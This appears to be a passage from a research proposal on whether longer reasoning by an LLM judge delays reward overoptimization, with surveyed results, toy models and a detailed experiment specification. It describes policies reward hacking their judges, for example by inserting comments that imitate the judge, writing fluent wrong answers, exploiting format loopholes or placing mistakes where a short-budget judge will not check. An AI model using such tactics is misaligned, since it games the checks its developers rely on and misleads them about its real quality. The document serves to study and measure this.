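Both versions of the judge had the same weights, so neither size nor training can explain the difference. This comparison is some of the best evidence that thinking protects a judge from overoptimization, and it is more direct than anything inferred from accuracy. However, it tests substantial reasoning against almost none, so it doesn't show whether a judge that already reasons would benefit from reasoning more. It also measures progress in training steps, so part of the difference could come from how fast the policies changed.

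Over the course of training, the standard judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its checks became superficial. Meanwhile, the policy had started to insert comments that imitated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training these appeared in about 90% of its responses. A thinking budget usually sets only a maximum, so a policy might learn to write responses that lead the judge to think less.

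In the main debate experiments, a second copy of the policy wrote a short critique of each solution for the judge to read. This raised peak accuracy to 74.7%, and accuracy did not fall afterward. The peak also came later, but partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the policy's solutions.

When the weakened judge read both a critique and the policy's rebuttal, it started out less accurate than the standard judge with only a critique, but its accuracy then fell at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this rate may matter more than starting accuracy for how well a judge's accuracy holds up, but a fixed test measures only starting accuracy.

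### Two routes to accuracy with opposite results

In the creative writing study by Raychev and colleagues, larger judges produced better policies, and the benefit continued when the judge was larger than the policy. The reasoning judges, which were also trained by a different method, were more accurate but usually produced worse policies, so a developer who chose between the judges by accuracy would usually have ended up with the worse policy.

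One possible reason is that the test responses differ from those the policy writes later. In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge on responses from the same 1.7-billion-parameter policy it would later score. This judge was a better source of reward than judges trained on other models' responses, and than the much larger gpt-oss-120b, which had no special training. When the training problems had hard-to-check answers, the policy trained with this judge averaged 43.4% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 36.0% for a policy trained with an 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model.

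Because of the difference in size, this comparison does not isolate the effect of thinking. It still suggests measuring accuracy on the policy's own responses, although that measurement goes out of date as training changes those responses.

### Choosing among 8 answers or 64

Best-of-n takes much less compute than reinforcement learning, so researchers have tested reasoning judges with it more often. In *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Process Evaluators*, judges chose among solutions from three models on seven benchmarks, mostly in maths, science and coding. Reasoning judges that chose among 8 solutions beat direct judges that chose among 64 by 4.3 to 6.6 points, with similar compute. The direct judges were different models trained to output scores, so reasoning wasn't the only difference.

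The researchers argue that this reduces the risk of overoptimization, because a judge that needs fewer draws has fewer chances to give a bad response a high score. That is a sound reason to stop at 8 draws, but it doesn't show how a reasoning judge would perform under more selection pressure.

By the usual formula, 8 draws correspond to 1.2 nats of KL distance and 64 draws to 3.2. Gao and colleagues traced the curve for scalar reward models out to about 10 nats. A decline can start early, since some of the direct judges leveled off or declined before 64 draws, and Zhou's coding judges accepted many more bad programs after only 16. But if the reasoning judges were tested only up to 8 draws, their decline could start anywhere beyond that.

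The best-of-n formula from 2022 shows how misleading the comparison could be. The direct judge from the earlier example has α = 1 and β = 0.2, and a hypothetical reasoning judge could have α = 1.5 and β = 0.4.

| Draws | KL distance | Gold reward, direct judge | Gold reward, reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 nats | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| 64 | 3.2 nats | 1.15 | 1.40 |
| About 1,400 | 6.25 nats | 1.25 | 1.25 |
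| 60,000 | 10 nats | 1.16 | 0.74 |

The reasoning judge does slightly better with 8 draws than the direct judge with 64, as in the experiment. But its gold reward peaks at 3.5 nats, while the direct judge's peaks at 6.25, and it then falls much further. Better performance at small n mostly reflects α, the initial slope. The position of the peak also depends on β, which has little effect on the curve at 8 draws.

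### When more draws stop helping

The earlier example of a judge that gives top marks to one bad response in 200 extends to a simple model of where the fall begins. Suppose the judge ranks ordinary responses perfectly by quality, which is spread evenly from 0 to 1, but gives its top score to a small share ε of responses that are worthless. The average quality of the response it picks from n draws is

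(1 − ε)ⁿ × n/(n + 1)

The first factor is the chance that the n draws include no worthless response. The second is the average quality of the best of n ordinary responses. The product is highest when n is close to 1/√ε.

| Share of worthless responses with the top score | Accuracy on random pairs | Best n | KL distance at best n | Quality at best n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 99.0% | 14 | 1.7 nats | 0.87 |
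| 1 in 1,000 | 99.8% | 31 | 2.5 nats | 0.94 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.98% | About 100 | 3.6 nats | 0.98 |

Making these errors 50 times rarer increases the best n from 14 to about 100 but accuracy by only one percentage point. A judge could also gain ten percentage points of accuracy by making fewer mistakes on ordinary responses, but quality would still fall as n grows if worthless responses kept getting top scores.

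In this model, any share above zero eventually causes a fall. Halder and Pehlevan, in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a threshold in a different model, where the task is linear regression and the judge scores sampled answers using its own linear model. If the judge's model is close enough to the true one, prediction error keeps shrinking as the number of samples grows. If it is too far away, there is a best number of samples, beyond which error can rise. If more thinking moved a judge across such a threshold, it would remove the fall instead of delaying it. Halder and Pehlevan treat their tests on real language models as qualitative checks, so the theory can't predict where the threshold lies for a real judge.

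*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that, as n grows, average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. If this held generally, researchers who saw gold reward start to fall could be sure they had found the peak.

The theorem is stated for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which appears to be too general. Suppose a response whose proxy score beats a share x of the others has quality 28x − 50x² + 26x³, which rises, falls and rises again as x goes from 0 to 1. Average quality is then 3.83 with one draw, 4.07 with two, 3.79 with ten and 3.95 with a hundred, so it changes direction twice as the number of draws grows. The theorem's conclusion does hold if quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. Nobody has shown this for reasoning judges,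 whose remaining errors may be concentrated among responses of a particular kind.

### How far the indirect argument reaches

If thinking improves a judge's accuracy on a varied set of the policy's own wrong answers, developers can reasonably expect better results from light optimization. They also have some reason to expect that the policy will exploit the judge's errors less severely. But they can't infer when gold reward will peak, because that depends on errors too rare to affect a test score and on responses the policy doesn't write until later in training.

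Experiments that change only the judge's thinking avoid this problem, but so far their results differ on how much that thinking matters. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the policy exploited the judge faster when the judge could hardly reason. When Raychev and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in an untuned 4B judge, the difference in peak quality was small enough to be noise.

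## How should the experiment be designed?

Researchers can isolate the effect of thinking by freezing one judge's weights and training otherwise identical policies against it, changing only how long it may reason before each verdict. Kenton and colleagues and Raychev and colleagues both made such comparisons, but with only two levels of thinking, so neither could show whether the benefit levels off or reverses. A stronger experiment needs to test more levels and control for everything else that changes when a judge writes more.

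### One judge with five budgets

Reasonable thinking budgets for the evaluator are 0, 250, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. The judges that Liu and colleagues trained averaged at most 982 tokens, so the two largest budgets go well beyond their range. Wu and colleagues' results give some reason to test budgets that large. When they raised the reasoning budget of QwQ-32B, an open model, from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions it correctly ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. On harmful requests, where the right response is more ambiguous, Qwen3-8B refused about 70% at every budget.

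The judge's training has to cover all five budgets. *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning at one fixed budget improves accuracy within that budget but reduces the gains from longer reasoning. A judge trained only at 1,000 tokens might therefore do badly at 16,000 even if longer reasoning generally helps. Researchers can avoid this by drawing a budget at random for each training example, cutting off the reasoning at that budget, and rewarding the judge for a correct verdict.

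The judge's instructions should stay the same at every budget. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) switched reasoning on and off through the system prompt, which told the judge either to rely on "first-order intuition" or to review the full history and justify its score. This changed the instructions along with the amount of reasoning. With a model that can answer with or without reasoning, such as Qwen3, the zero budget can be an empty reasoning block under the usual instructions. The judge's visible reply should contain only the score, because an explanation there would let it reason outside its budget.

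### How to enforce a budget

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced budget forcing, a method in which software monitors the reasoning as the model writes it. When the reasoning reaches its length limit, the software inserts the marker that ends it, so the model has to answer at once. If the model writes that marker early, the software replaces it with the word "Wait", which usually makes the model continue. Extending the reasoning this way raised the model's accuracy on a set of competition problems from 50% to 57%.

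| Method | How it works | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off | Software ends the reasoning at a limit | The judge may have to guess partway through, mostly on long or difficult responses |
| Extending | Software adds "Wait" when the judge tries to stop | The judge may repeat itself or abandon a correct verdict |
| Effort setting | A keyword asks for more or less reasoning | The style of reasoning may change along with its length, which still varies from case to case |

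*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that each reduction in the limit turned some correct answers into wrong ones, because the models had to answer too soon. Models trained on short reasoning were affected more. In policy training, a policy could also learn to put its mistakes late in a long response, where a judge limited to 250 tokens would not check them. This would be a real weakness of small budgets, so the experiment should measure it rather than try to prevent it.

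Extending the reasoning has worse side effects. The same study found that models became inconsistent and repetitive when "Wait" was added repeatedly. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) rotated four phrases to avoid loops, but its 7-billion-parameter model still performed worse at eight extensions. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the gains from extension eventually flatten and the model's context window limits its length, whereas shortening the reasoning has predictable effects.

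Cutting off the judge's reasoning is therefore the better main method. It also makes the budgets easy to compare. If the judge isn't told its limit, the first 250 tokens of its reasoning have the same distribution at every nonzero budget, and larger budgets differ only in the reasoning after that.

A token limit has no effect on a judge that stops well before reaching it, as the judges trained by Liu and colleagues usually did. Limits of 4,000 and 16,000 tokens would then be almost the same condition. Researchers can run a pilot on about 500 responses to check that the average number of tokens used at least doubles from each nonzero budget to the next. If it doesn't, they should train the judge to reason for longer or drop the largest budget.

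### A separate judge for each budget

In a second arm, researchers train five judges from the same base model, one for each thinking budget. They use the shared judge to measure how extra thinking affects an existing judge, and the separate judges to determine which budget a developer should choose before training one.

Results could differ between the two arms. A judge trained for 250 tokens might go straight to the most likely flaw, while the shared judge might still be restating the question when its reasoning is cut off. If longer budgets help only in the shared arm, cutting off the reasoning probably made the short-budget verdicts worse. If they help only in the separate arm, the benefit probably comes from what the judges learned in training.

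All five judges should train on the same labelled examples for the same number of updates, and learn only from whether their verdicts were right. If they also imitated another model's reasoning, the long-budget judges would have far more text to learn from than the short-budget ones. The judges that Liu and colleagues trained without imitation were open to ordinary reward hacking, which is useful here because the experiment measures where the peak falls and so needs runs that have one.

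### A gold standard with different errors

The main runs should use tasks with an objective check, such as competition mathematics with answer keys or programming with unit tests. Neither the judge nor the policy should see the keys or tests.

The checking software needs an audit too. Wang examined 300 answers that a judge had accepted but his software had marked wrong, taken from runs in which the policy's answer format had drifted. The software had made a parsing error in 17 of them, 12 of which came from runs that paired his larger policy with his strongest judge. Such errors make a good judge look easier to fool than it is. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) compared their checker with a blind hand check of 200 responses. The two agreed on 195, and the other five were correct answers in the wrong format.

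For open-ended requests, a larger model from the judge's own family is a poor safeguard, even though it is the obvious choice. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou trained a policy against a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge and then had other judges score its answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
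| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |

The 14B judge accepted 20 percentage points more of the policy's wrong answers after training, even though the policy never trained against that judge. In another test, Zhou trained a policy against a panel of three smaller judges from different families, and the share of wrong answers that the 14B judge accepted rose from 56% to 85%. A larger model may make fewer mistakes overall than smaller judges but still make the ones that a policy learns to exploit.

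Using a judge from a different model family helps only sometimes. The Llama judge's acceptance rate rose by 9 points, but the Gemma judge ended up accepting more wrong answers than the judge used in training. The gold judge for open-ended requests should come from a different developer than the proxy judge and the policy, and it should play no part in training the proxy. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model and proxies from different developers (Llama-based and Qwen3, respectively), but the gold model also labelled the proxies' training data. In this experiment, those labels can come from human ratings instead.

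The gold judge should score all the saved responses in one pass at the end, in random order and with its version fixed. Otherwise, an update by the provider halfway through could look like a change in the policies.

Because the gold judge can still be fooled, people should also rate some of the responses. Each rater sees the request and two responses, one from a training checkpoint and one from the starting policy, without knowing which is which or what budget the judge had. Raters need time to check facts, since a trained policy may write fluent errors. The rated checkpoints should be evenly spaced in d, the square root of KL distance. If researchers chose the checkpoints that the gold judge scored highest, the judge's errors would determine which responses people saw.

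### Controls for rival explanations

If gold reward peaks higher when the judge thinks for longer, there are several possible explanations unrelated to the content of the reasoning, and others that concern the training setup.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| A larger non-reasoning judge with equal agreement | Thinking helps only because it makes the judge more accurate |
| 16 verdicts of 250 tokens each, averaged | Extra tokens help only by averaging out noise |
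| 1,000 tokens of meaningless filler | Extra computation helps whatever the text contains |
| The 4,000-token judge with added noise | Budgets differ only in how much the scores vary |
| Training on the answer key | The training settings limit quality, whichever judge is used |
| A planted flaw | The runs are too short or weak for hacking to appear |

Judges can be matched on agreement, since the 14B judge with rubrics and the 8B reasoning judge trained by Liu and colleagues had nearly equal agreement. That pair isn't a clean control, because only the 8B judge had imitated the gold judge's reasoning. For a cleaner control, researchers can train a larger judge to give scores directly, save checkpoints, and use the one whose agreement is within a point of the 4,000-token judge's. They should measure agreement on responses from several models, including the policy's wrong answers.

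Averaging 16 short verdicts uses as many reasoning tokens as one chain of 4,000 but reduces only the noise. If the averaged judge produces the same curve as the long-thinking one, longer chains have no advantage over averaging. Raychev and colleagues found that majority votes over 5 or 16 verdicts made their reasoning judges only modestly more accurate, but they used single verdicts in policy training.

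Filler is harder to get right because it can itself raise or lower accuracy. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested models on questions that require recalling two facts and adding them. Fifty counting tokens raised one model's accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6%, but filler gave no benefit when it came before the question. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a model that multiplied correctly about 91% of the time gained 1.5 points with Fibonacci numbers as filler but fell to almost 0% with lists of animals or colours. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found that more than 64 padding tokens severely hurt all but one of the models it tested.

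The filler should therefore go between the response and the verdict. Researchers can try dots, counting and line breaks in a pilot, then use whichever gives the highest agreement. This tests the rival explanation in its strongest form. If every kind of filler makes the judge worse, researchers can't tell whether the extra computation is useless or the filler confused the judge.

To match the noise, researchers first score the same responses many times at each budget. Suppose the variance between repeated scores is 1.0 with 250 tokens and 0.4 with 4,000. Adding random noise with a variance of 0.6 to the 4,000-token judge's scores makes the two judges equally noisy. Any remaining difference between their curves must come from something else, most likely their consistent errors. If the longer-thinking judge is noisier, researchers add the noise to the other judge's scores instead.

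Training on the answer key shows what a policy can achieve with a perfect reward under the same settings. In Wang's experiments, the larger policy clearly improved under this control. The smaller one gained only 2.2 points, with an interval that included zero, so its lack of progress when trained against the judges was little evidence about the judges themselves. Researchers should run this control first and choose another policy or task if quality doesn't clearly rise. This control doesn't work for open-ended requests, because a gold judge used as the reward would no longer be an independent measure.

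A planted flaw guards against the opposite mistake, in which a judge looks robust only because the policy never stumbled on its weaknesses. Lyu and colleagues trained policies on mathematics against judges that compare answers with a reference. They predicted which trick a policy would exploit first from a simple product:

exposure = responses per step × share that use the trick × share of those that the judge accepts

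The first trick to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12 main runs with exploitation, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. No trick with an exposure below about 1.9 took hold within the 300 steps of those runs. Before the researchers planted any tricks, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 responses used one of the 14 kinds they studied, so a judge could accept all 14 and still seem safe in a short run.

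As a check on their setup, Lyu and colleagues trained a policy against a judge that accepted every answer without a box around it. The policy began to exploit this at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples. A similar check here could use an evaluator that gives the top score to any response containing a chosen phrase. Light fine-tuning beforehand would make the policy use the phrase in about 2% of its responses, so about 10 of the 512 responses per step would initially contain it. If gold reward didn't fall even in this run, flat curves in the other runs would be weak evidence against overoptimization.

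### Optimizers, policies and prompts

Best-of-n should come first because it takes less compute and how fast the policy learns can't affect it. With 4,096 responses to each of 128 problems, the curve extends to about 7.3 nats, past the 6.25-nat peak in the earlier worked example, though a better judge could peak later. The judge can write one chain of reasoning of up to 16,000 tokens for each response, and the software can record a verdict at each token budget. The verdicts at all nonzero budgets are then based on the same responses and the same reasoning up to the cutoff, so chance differences between samples largely cancel out. The zero-budget verdict comes from a separate call.

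The next step is reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted like early stopping, so it could hide the decline this experiment is meant to measure.

The experiment should divide by a constant instead of by each group's score spread, as GRPO usually does. Dividing by each group's spread magnifies noise near the score ceiling. Without any division, a judge that spreads its scores widely would move the policy faster than one that gives similar scores. Researchers can set the constant separately for each budget, using the typical spread within groups at the start of training.

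The experiment needs at least two policies, one clearly weaker than the judge and one about as capable. Raychev and colleagues found that larger policies peaked sooner against a reasoning judge, so a benefit seen with a weak policy might not carry over to a strong one. The policies should come from a different model family than the judge, to reduce the mistakes they share.

The problems must be hard enough. Lyu and colleagues ran 12 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the problems were easy or hard. In seven pairs, a trick took hold on the hard problems alone, and it never happened on the easy ones. GRPO helps to explain this. If the judge accepts a share q of the responses in a group of eight and gives each of those a reward of 1, an accepted response has an advantage of

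√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

An accepted response's scaled advantage is 1.87 when the judge accepts 20% of responses and 0.69 when it accepts 65%. Dividing by a constant instead narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because the unscaled advantages are 0.80 and 0.35. An experiment on easy problems might therefore find no hacking at any budget. About half the problems should be ones the starting policy solves once or twice in eight attempts, and the rest should be easier, so that the policy also has room for ordinary improvement.

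Each run should continue until d is twice its value at the gold peak, or for 2,000 steps if reaching that point takes too long or no peak appears. One reason for such long runs is that Liu and colleagues saw a late surge in gold reward. Every condition also needs several seeds, because the timing of hacking varies widely between runs with identical settings.

### What to log

KL measurements are easy to lose, so it is safer to estimate KL distance on sampled responses to held-out problems and to save the raw values and model weights at every evaluation. In his first eight runs, Wang recorded KL distance only for each policy's most likely answers, so he had no value for the answers it sampled. In one comparison, Raychev and colleagues smoothed the values before saving them. They also saved responses every 10 steps but model weights only every 50, which limits what anyone can measure afterwards.

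Response length can reveal hacking before anyone reads the text. In Zhou's three Gemma runs that showed hacking, the share of responses that hit the length limit rose from 14% to 40–44%, while in the two clean runs it ended at 12% and 23%. Judges can also accept wrong answers that are unfinished. One of Wang's judges accepted 97% of the wrong answers cut off at 256 tokens.

Score ceilings matter more than usual here because they may depend on the thinking budget. After a long chain of reasoning, a judge often puts nearly all its probability on one number, so even a probability-weighted score may be close to a whole number. Larger budgets could therefore produce more ties within groups, which would make the judge look more robust than it is. Researchers should record the share of responses that get the top score and the share of groups whose scores are all equal.

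Invalid verdicts, those with no readable score, may be more common at some budgets, and how researchers handle them changes the reward. Zhou counted cut-off verdicts on programs as rejections, and they made up to 12.5% of the total. In training, that rule would punish any response that makes the judge reach its length limit. Raychev and colleagues judged each pair in both orders and counted an invalid verdict as zero, so a single valid verdict could decide the result. A more neutral rule is to ask the judge once more and, if that fails, leave the response out of its group.

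The log should also include the number of tokens the judge uses, since it can shrink during training, as it did for Kenton and colleagues.

### A complete specification

The models named below are examples that allow comparison with earlier studies. A laboratory could substitute newer models if the judge, the policies and the gold judge still come from different families.

| Part | Specification |
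|---|---|
| Judge | Qwen3-8B, trained by reinforcement learning with a random budget for each example, then frozen. Labels come from answer keys for mathematics and human ratings for open-ended requests. It scores each response from 0 to 9, and the reward is the probability-weighted score. |
| Budgets | 0, 250, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, with identical instructions. Software cuts off the reasoning at the limit and never extends it. |
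| Pilot | 500 responses, each scored 16 times at every budget. Check that tokens used at least double between nonzero budgets. Measure agreement and score variance, and choose the filler. |
| Separate judges | Five judges from the same base model, one per budget, with the same examples and number of updates. |
| Policies | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. |
| Main task | Competition mathematics, half of it solved once or twice in eight attempts by the starting policy. Hidden answer keys give the gold reward. Two people check 200 labels by hand, including answers that the judge accepted and the key rejected. |
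| Open-ended task | Requests from Tulu 3, with budgets of 0, 1,000 and 16,000 and the 8B policy. The gold judge is a frontier model from a developer other than Alibaba or Meta, and has no role in training the judge. |
| Human ratings | Checkpoints at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each open-ended run's final d. Three raters compare responses to 100 requests per checkpoint with the starting policy's, without knowing the source. |
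| Best-of-n | 128 mathematics problems, 4,096 responses each, for both policies. One chain per response supplies the verdicts at all nonzero budgets. |
| Reinforcement learning | GRPO with 64 prompts and 8 responses per prompt at each step, learning rate 10⁻⁶, no KL penalty, and advantages divided by a constant set at step 0. |
| Length of runs | Until d is twice its value at the gold peak, or 2,000 steps. |
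| Main runs | 5 budgets × 2 policies × 4 seeds = 40 |
| Runs with separate judges | 5 budgets × 8B policy × 3 seeds = 15 |
| Open-ended runs | 3 budgets × 8B policy × 3 seeds = 9 |
| Judge controls | Matched non-reasoning judge, averaged short verdicts, filler and added noise, each with the 8B policy and 3 seeds = 12 |
| Answer-key control | 2 policies × 3 seeds = 6, before the other runs |
| Planted flaw | 1 run with the 8B policy, also before the main runs |
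| Total | 83 reinforcement learning runs |
| Evaluation | Every 20 steps on 500 held-out problems, with four sampled answers and one most-likely answer to each. Save the responses and the weights. |
| Log at every evaluation | Raw KL distance on sampled responses, proxy and gold reward, response length, share of responses cut off, judge tokens used, share of top scores, share of groups with equal scores, and share of invalid verdicts. |
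| Fixed in advance | All the settings above, the rule for invalid verdicts, and a written prediction of which budgets will produce the earliest and lowest peaks. |

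## How should the results be read, and what would the experiment cost?

To find out whether thinking moved the peak, researchers have to estimate its position and height in every run and compare them across thinking budgets.

### Fitting a curve to each run

Multiplying out the reinforcement learning formula from 2022 gives

R = α·d − β·(d log d)

Gold reward is then a weighted sum of two known quantities, so ordinary linear regression gives α and β. For best-of-n, d² replaces d log d. The fit should leave out checkpoints below about 1 nat because Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula is unreliable near the starting point. R is the gain over the starting policy, so an error in that policy's score shifts the whole curve. That score therefore needs several times as many samples as the others.

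A run of 2,000 steps has 100 checkpoints, but they share a random seed and a set of test problems, so they are far from 100 independent measurements. Researchers should fit each run separately and treat each seed as one independent measurement. Suppose four runs at the same budget peak at 15, 18, 23 and 31 nats. Averaging on a log scale gives 21 nats, with a 95% interval from 13 to 35.

With intervals this wide, the experiment can detect only large differences between two budgets. In Wang's runs, the logarithm of the onset step had a standard deviation of about 0.22 between seeds. If d at the peak varies as much, four seeds per budget can separate two budgets only when d at one peak is about 1.5 times d at the other. A trend across all four nonzero budgets is easier to detect, and a steady increase in d of about 11% each time the tokens quadruple would be enough. The trend should use the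 logarithm of the number of tokens the judge wrote, not of its token limit. The zero budget needs a separate comparison because zero has no logarithm.

The highest score among 100 noisy checkpoints overstates the true peak. Raychev and colleagues also averaged each run's five best checkpoints, which reduced the non-reasoning judges' mean advantage from 126 to 107 Elo points. A cleaner method is to choose the checkpoint using half of the held-out problems and measure its score on the other half.

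Researchers can test which coefficient changes by fitting all the runs together four times, letting α, β, both or neither vary with the logarithm of the tokens used. The best of the four fits is the one that most accurately predicts a seed left out of the fitting. If more thinking has the same effect as a larger proxy did in 2022, only β will fall under reinforcement learning.

β is a poor guide on its own, though. In the earlier toy model, removing all of a judge's noise raises α from 1 to 1.15 and β from 0.2 to 0.27, while the height stays at 1.25. Going by β, the judge would look easier to exploit. The height is a better test of whether the judge improved, and the coefficients help to explain why.

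### Runs that end before their peak

Some runs will reach 2,000 steps with gold reward still rising. The standard treatment in survival analysis is to record the peak as censored, meaning that it comes after the last measurement. Medical studies do the same for patients who are still alive when the study ends. Dropping these runs would exclude the judges that delayed overoptimization longest, and counting the last checkpoint as the peak would place it too early.

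Let μ be the mean of log d at the peak for one budget, σ its standard deviation across seeds, and z = (log d − μ)/σ. A run with an observed peak contributes φ(z)/σ to the likelihood, where φ is the normal density. A censored run contributes 1 − Φ(z), the probability that its peak lies beyond its last d. The estimates of μ and σ maximize the product of these contributions over all runs.

Wang used this censored model to estimate onset. Against his strongest judge, the smaller policy reached the 0.5 level at step 119 in one run, but the other three runs ended at steps 150, 150 and 250 without reaching it. The model gives an onset of 192, compared with 119 if those three runs are dropped and an average of 161 if their last steps are counted as onsets. Wang could make this estimate from one observed onset only because he assumed the same spread for every pairing of policy and judge and estimated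 that spread mostly from the other pairings.

A high point is a peak only if gold reward falls afterwards, so the experiment needs a rule for deciding whether it has fallen. One option is to require three consecutive evaluations at least two standard errors below the high point, and to treat the run as censored otherwise. The model also assumes that every run would eventually peak. If gold reward never falls in the 16,000-token runs, researchers can't tell a very late peak from no peak, and they should report how far the runs went.

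### When the formulas do not fit

A close fit is weak evidence for a formula, because another formula may fit just as closely. Aouad and colleagues gave each formula two free parameters and compared their prediction errors prompt by prompt, correcting for the number of comparisons. A more demanding test is to fit each formula to the first half of the range and predict the second half, much as Gao and colleagues did for best-of-n.

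If the prediction fails, researchers can fit a smooth curve with no assumed shape and read the peak from that. They can also compare gold reward at fixed distances, such as 5, 10, 20 and 40 nats. Neither formula would fit a late surge like the one Liu and colleagues saw. Researchers can legitimately exclude the surge only under a rule written before the runs, since otherwise they could choose whichever cutoff made the result look best.

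### Why fix the analysis in advance?

Researchers could define the peak in three ways (the raw maximum, a smooth curve or the formula) and measure it in steps or KL distance. They could also keep or drop the early checkpoints and choose between two rules for badly formatted answers. These choices allow 24 different analyses, and with only a few seeds per budget, one of them may well show a delay by chance.

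*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of faulty automatic tests used as rewards, shows how much such choices can matter. Changing which problems counted as exposed to the fault moved one estimated effect from 0.96 to 3.50 points. The effect's t statistic ranged from 1.1 to 4.0, and the usual threshold for statistical significance is about 2.

Wang wrote a specification before each stage of his study and recorded its cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. By one of his written rules, policy size affected onset only under the strongest judge. He reported this conclusion but did not adopt it, because the two policies' onsets under that judge differed by a factor of 2.1 at the 0.5 level but only 1.1 at the 0.3 level. Without the specification, readers couldn't have known which level he chose first.

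Predictions also need numerical thresholds. Before each of 16 training runs, *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) predicted whether late hacking would stay below 2% or reach at least 10%, and 13 of the predictions were correct. One method left hacking at 2.19%, which could have passed as a success under a vaguer prediction.

Several predictions about the same outcome should count as one prediction. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), a study of reward gaming, registered 94 predictions and grouped them into 23 hypotheses. Fourteen of the hypotheses held up, and the failures led to a narrower claim in the paper's title. In the thinking experiment, a later peak in d and a later peak in KL distance are the same finding.

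The registration should also include the number of seeds and the stopping rule. If researchers keep adding seeds until a difference becomes significant, they will find false differences far more often than the stated 5%. A compute limit can force changes to the plan. Wang skipped a planned third seed to stay within his compute limit, but he listed this as a deviation.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) recommends fixing the prompts, sampling settings, parsing rules and eligible models in advance. It also proposes confirming the result on a model that doesn't yet exist at registration, because prompts tuned to produce a finding on one model often fail to reproduce it on the next. The best-of-n part of this experiment is cheap enough to repeat with a newer judge.

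### What each outcome would mean

| Peak when the judge thinks longer | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Later in steps only | The policy learned more slowly. Developers have more time to stop but get no better policy. |
| Later in KL distance, same height | The policy drifted in ways that affect neither reward or, in best-of-n, the judge became noisier. |
| Later and higher | The judge has less bias that the policy can exploit. This is the result that would justify longer thinking. |
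| Same position, higher | The judge improved without delaying overoptimization, perhaps because it lost both noise and bias. |
| No fall under the gold judge that labelled the training data, but a fall under an independent standard | The policy exploited errors that the two judges share. Overoptimization occurred, and the first gold judge missed it. |
| No change | Longer thinking has little effect at these budgets, provided the intervals are narrow. |
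| Earlier, same height | In best-of-n, the judge became less noisy, so fewer draws give the same quality. |
| Earlier and lower | Longer reasoning gave the policy more to exploit. |

A finding of no change requires a margin, set beforehand, for how small a difference counts as none. Wang counted two judges' plateaus as equivalent if the whole interval for their difference lay within 0.15 of zero, and his comparison met this test with an interval from −0.106 to 0.143. A wide interval around zero would mean the experiment was too small to show whether anything changed.

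### The cost of the reinforcement learning runs

Each long run by Liu and colleagues took about 7,680 GPU-hours (64 A100s for 120 hours), half of them for the judge. Testing four thinking budgets with three seeds and two policies would take 24 such runs, or about 184,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the experiment would cost about $370,000.

The flat price is misleading when budgets differ this much, because their judge averaged 982 tokens of thinking. The table assumes the policy's half of the cost stays fixed and the judge's half grows in proportion to its tokens.

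| Budget | Processor-hours per run | Eight runs (two policies, four seeds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,840 | 31,000 |
| 250 | 4,800 | 38,000 |
| 1,000 | 7,680 | 61,000 |
| 4,000 | 19,200 | 154,000 |
| 16,000 | 65,280 | 522,000 |

The 40 main runs would take about 806,000 hours, and the largest budget, 16,000 tokens, accounts for 65% of that. Without it, the total is about 284,000 hours. It therefore makes sense to run the other budgets first and the largest only if the peak is still getting higher at 4,000 tokens.

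These figures are for reserved machine time, and the actual computation may take much less. The judge in a long run generated between 1.2 and 9.7 billion tokens, depending on whether the reported batch size counts responses or prompts. Assuming one A100 generates 2,000 tokens per second across many parallel responses, this would take 170 to 1,300 of the 3,840 reserved hours. Better scheduling could lower the cost considerably.

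Human ratings add to the cost. Nine open-ended runs, with four checkpoints per run, 100 requests per checkpoint and three raters per request, require 10,800 comparisons. At five minutes each, the comparisons would take 900 hours.

Wang's whole small-model study, with 42 training runs, used about 67 A100-hours, less than 1% of the compute for one long run at the larger scale. His judges answered in one token, but even a few thousand tokens of reasoning would be practical with 64 responses per step. Small-model runs like these could test whether thinking delays the onset of overoptimization or lowers the plateau. They could locate a peak in quality only if the policy also improved, and Wang's barely did.

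### The cheap version

A best-of-n study with 300 prompts, 4,096 responses per prompt and 1,000 judge tokens per response needs about 1.2 billion judge tokens for one budget. Generating them at 2,000 tokens per second takes about 170 processor-hours. Using 300 prompts instead of the 128 in the specification makes the random error about a third smaller.

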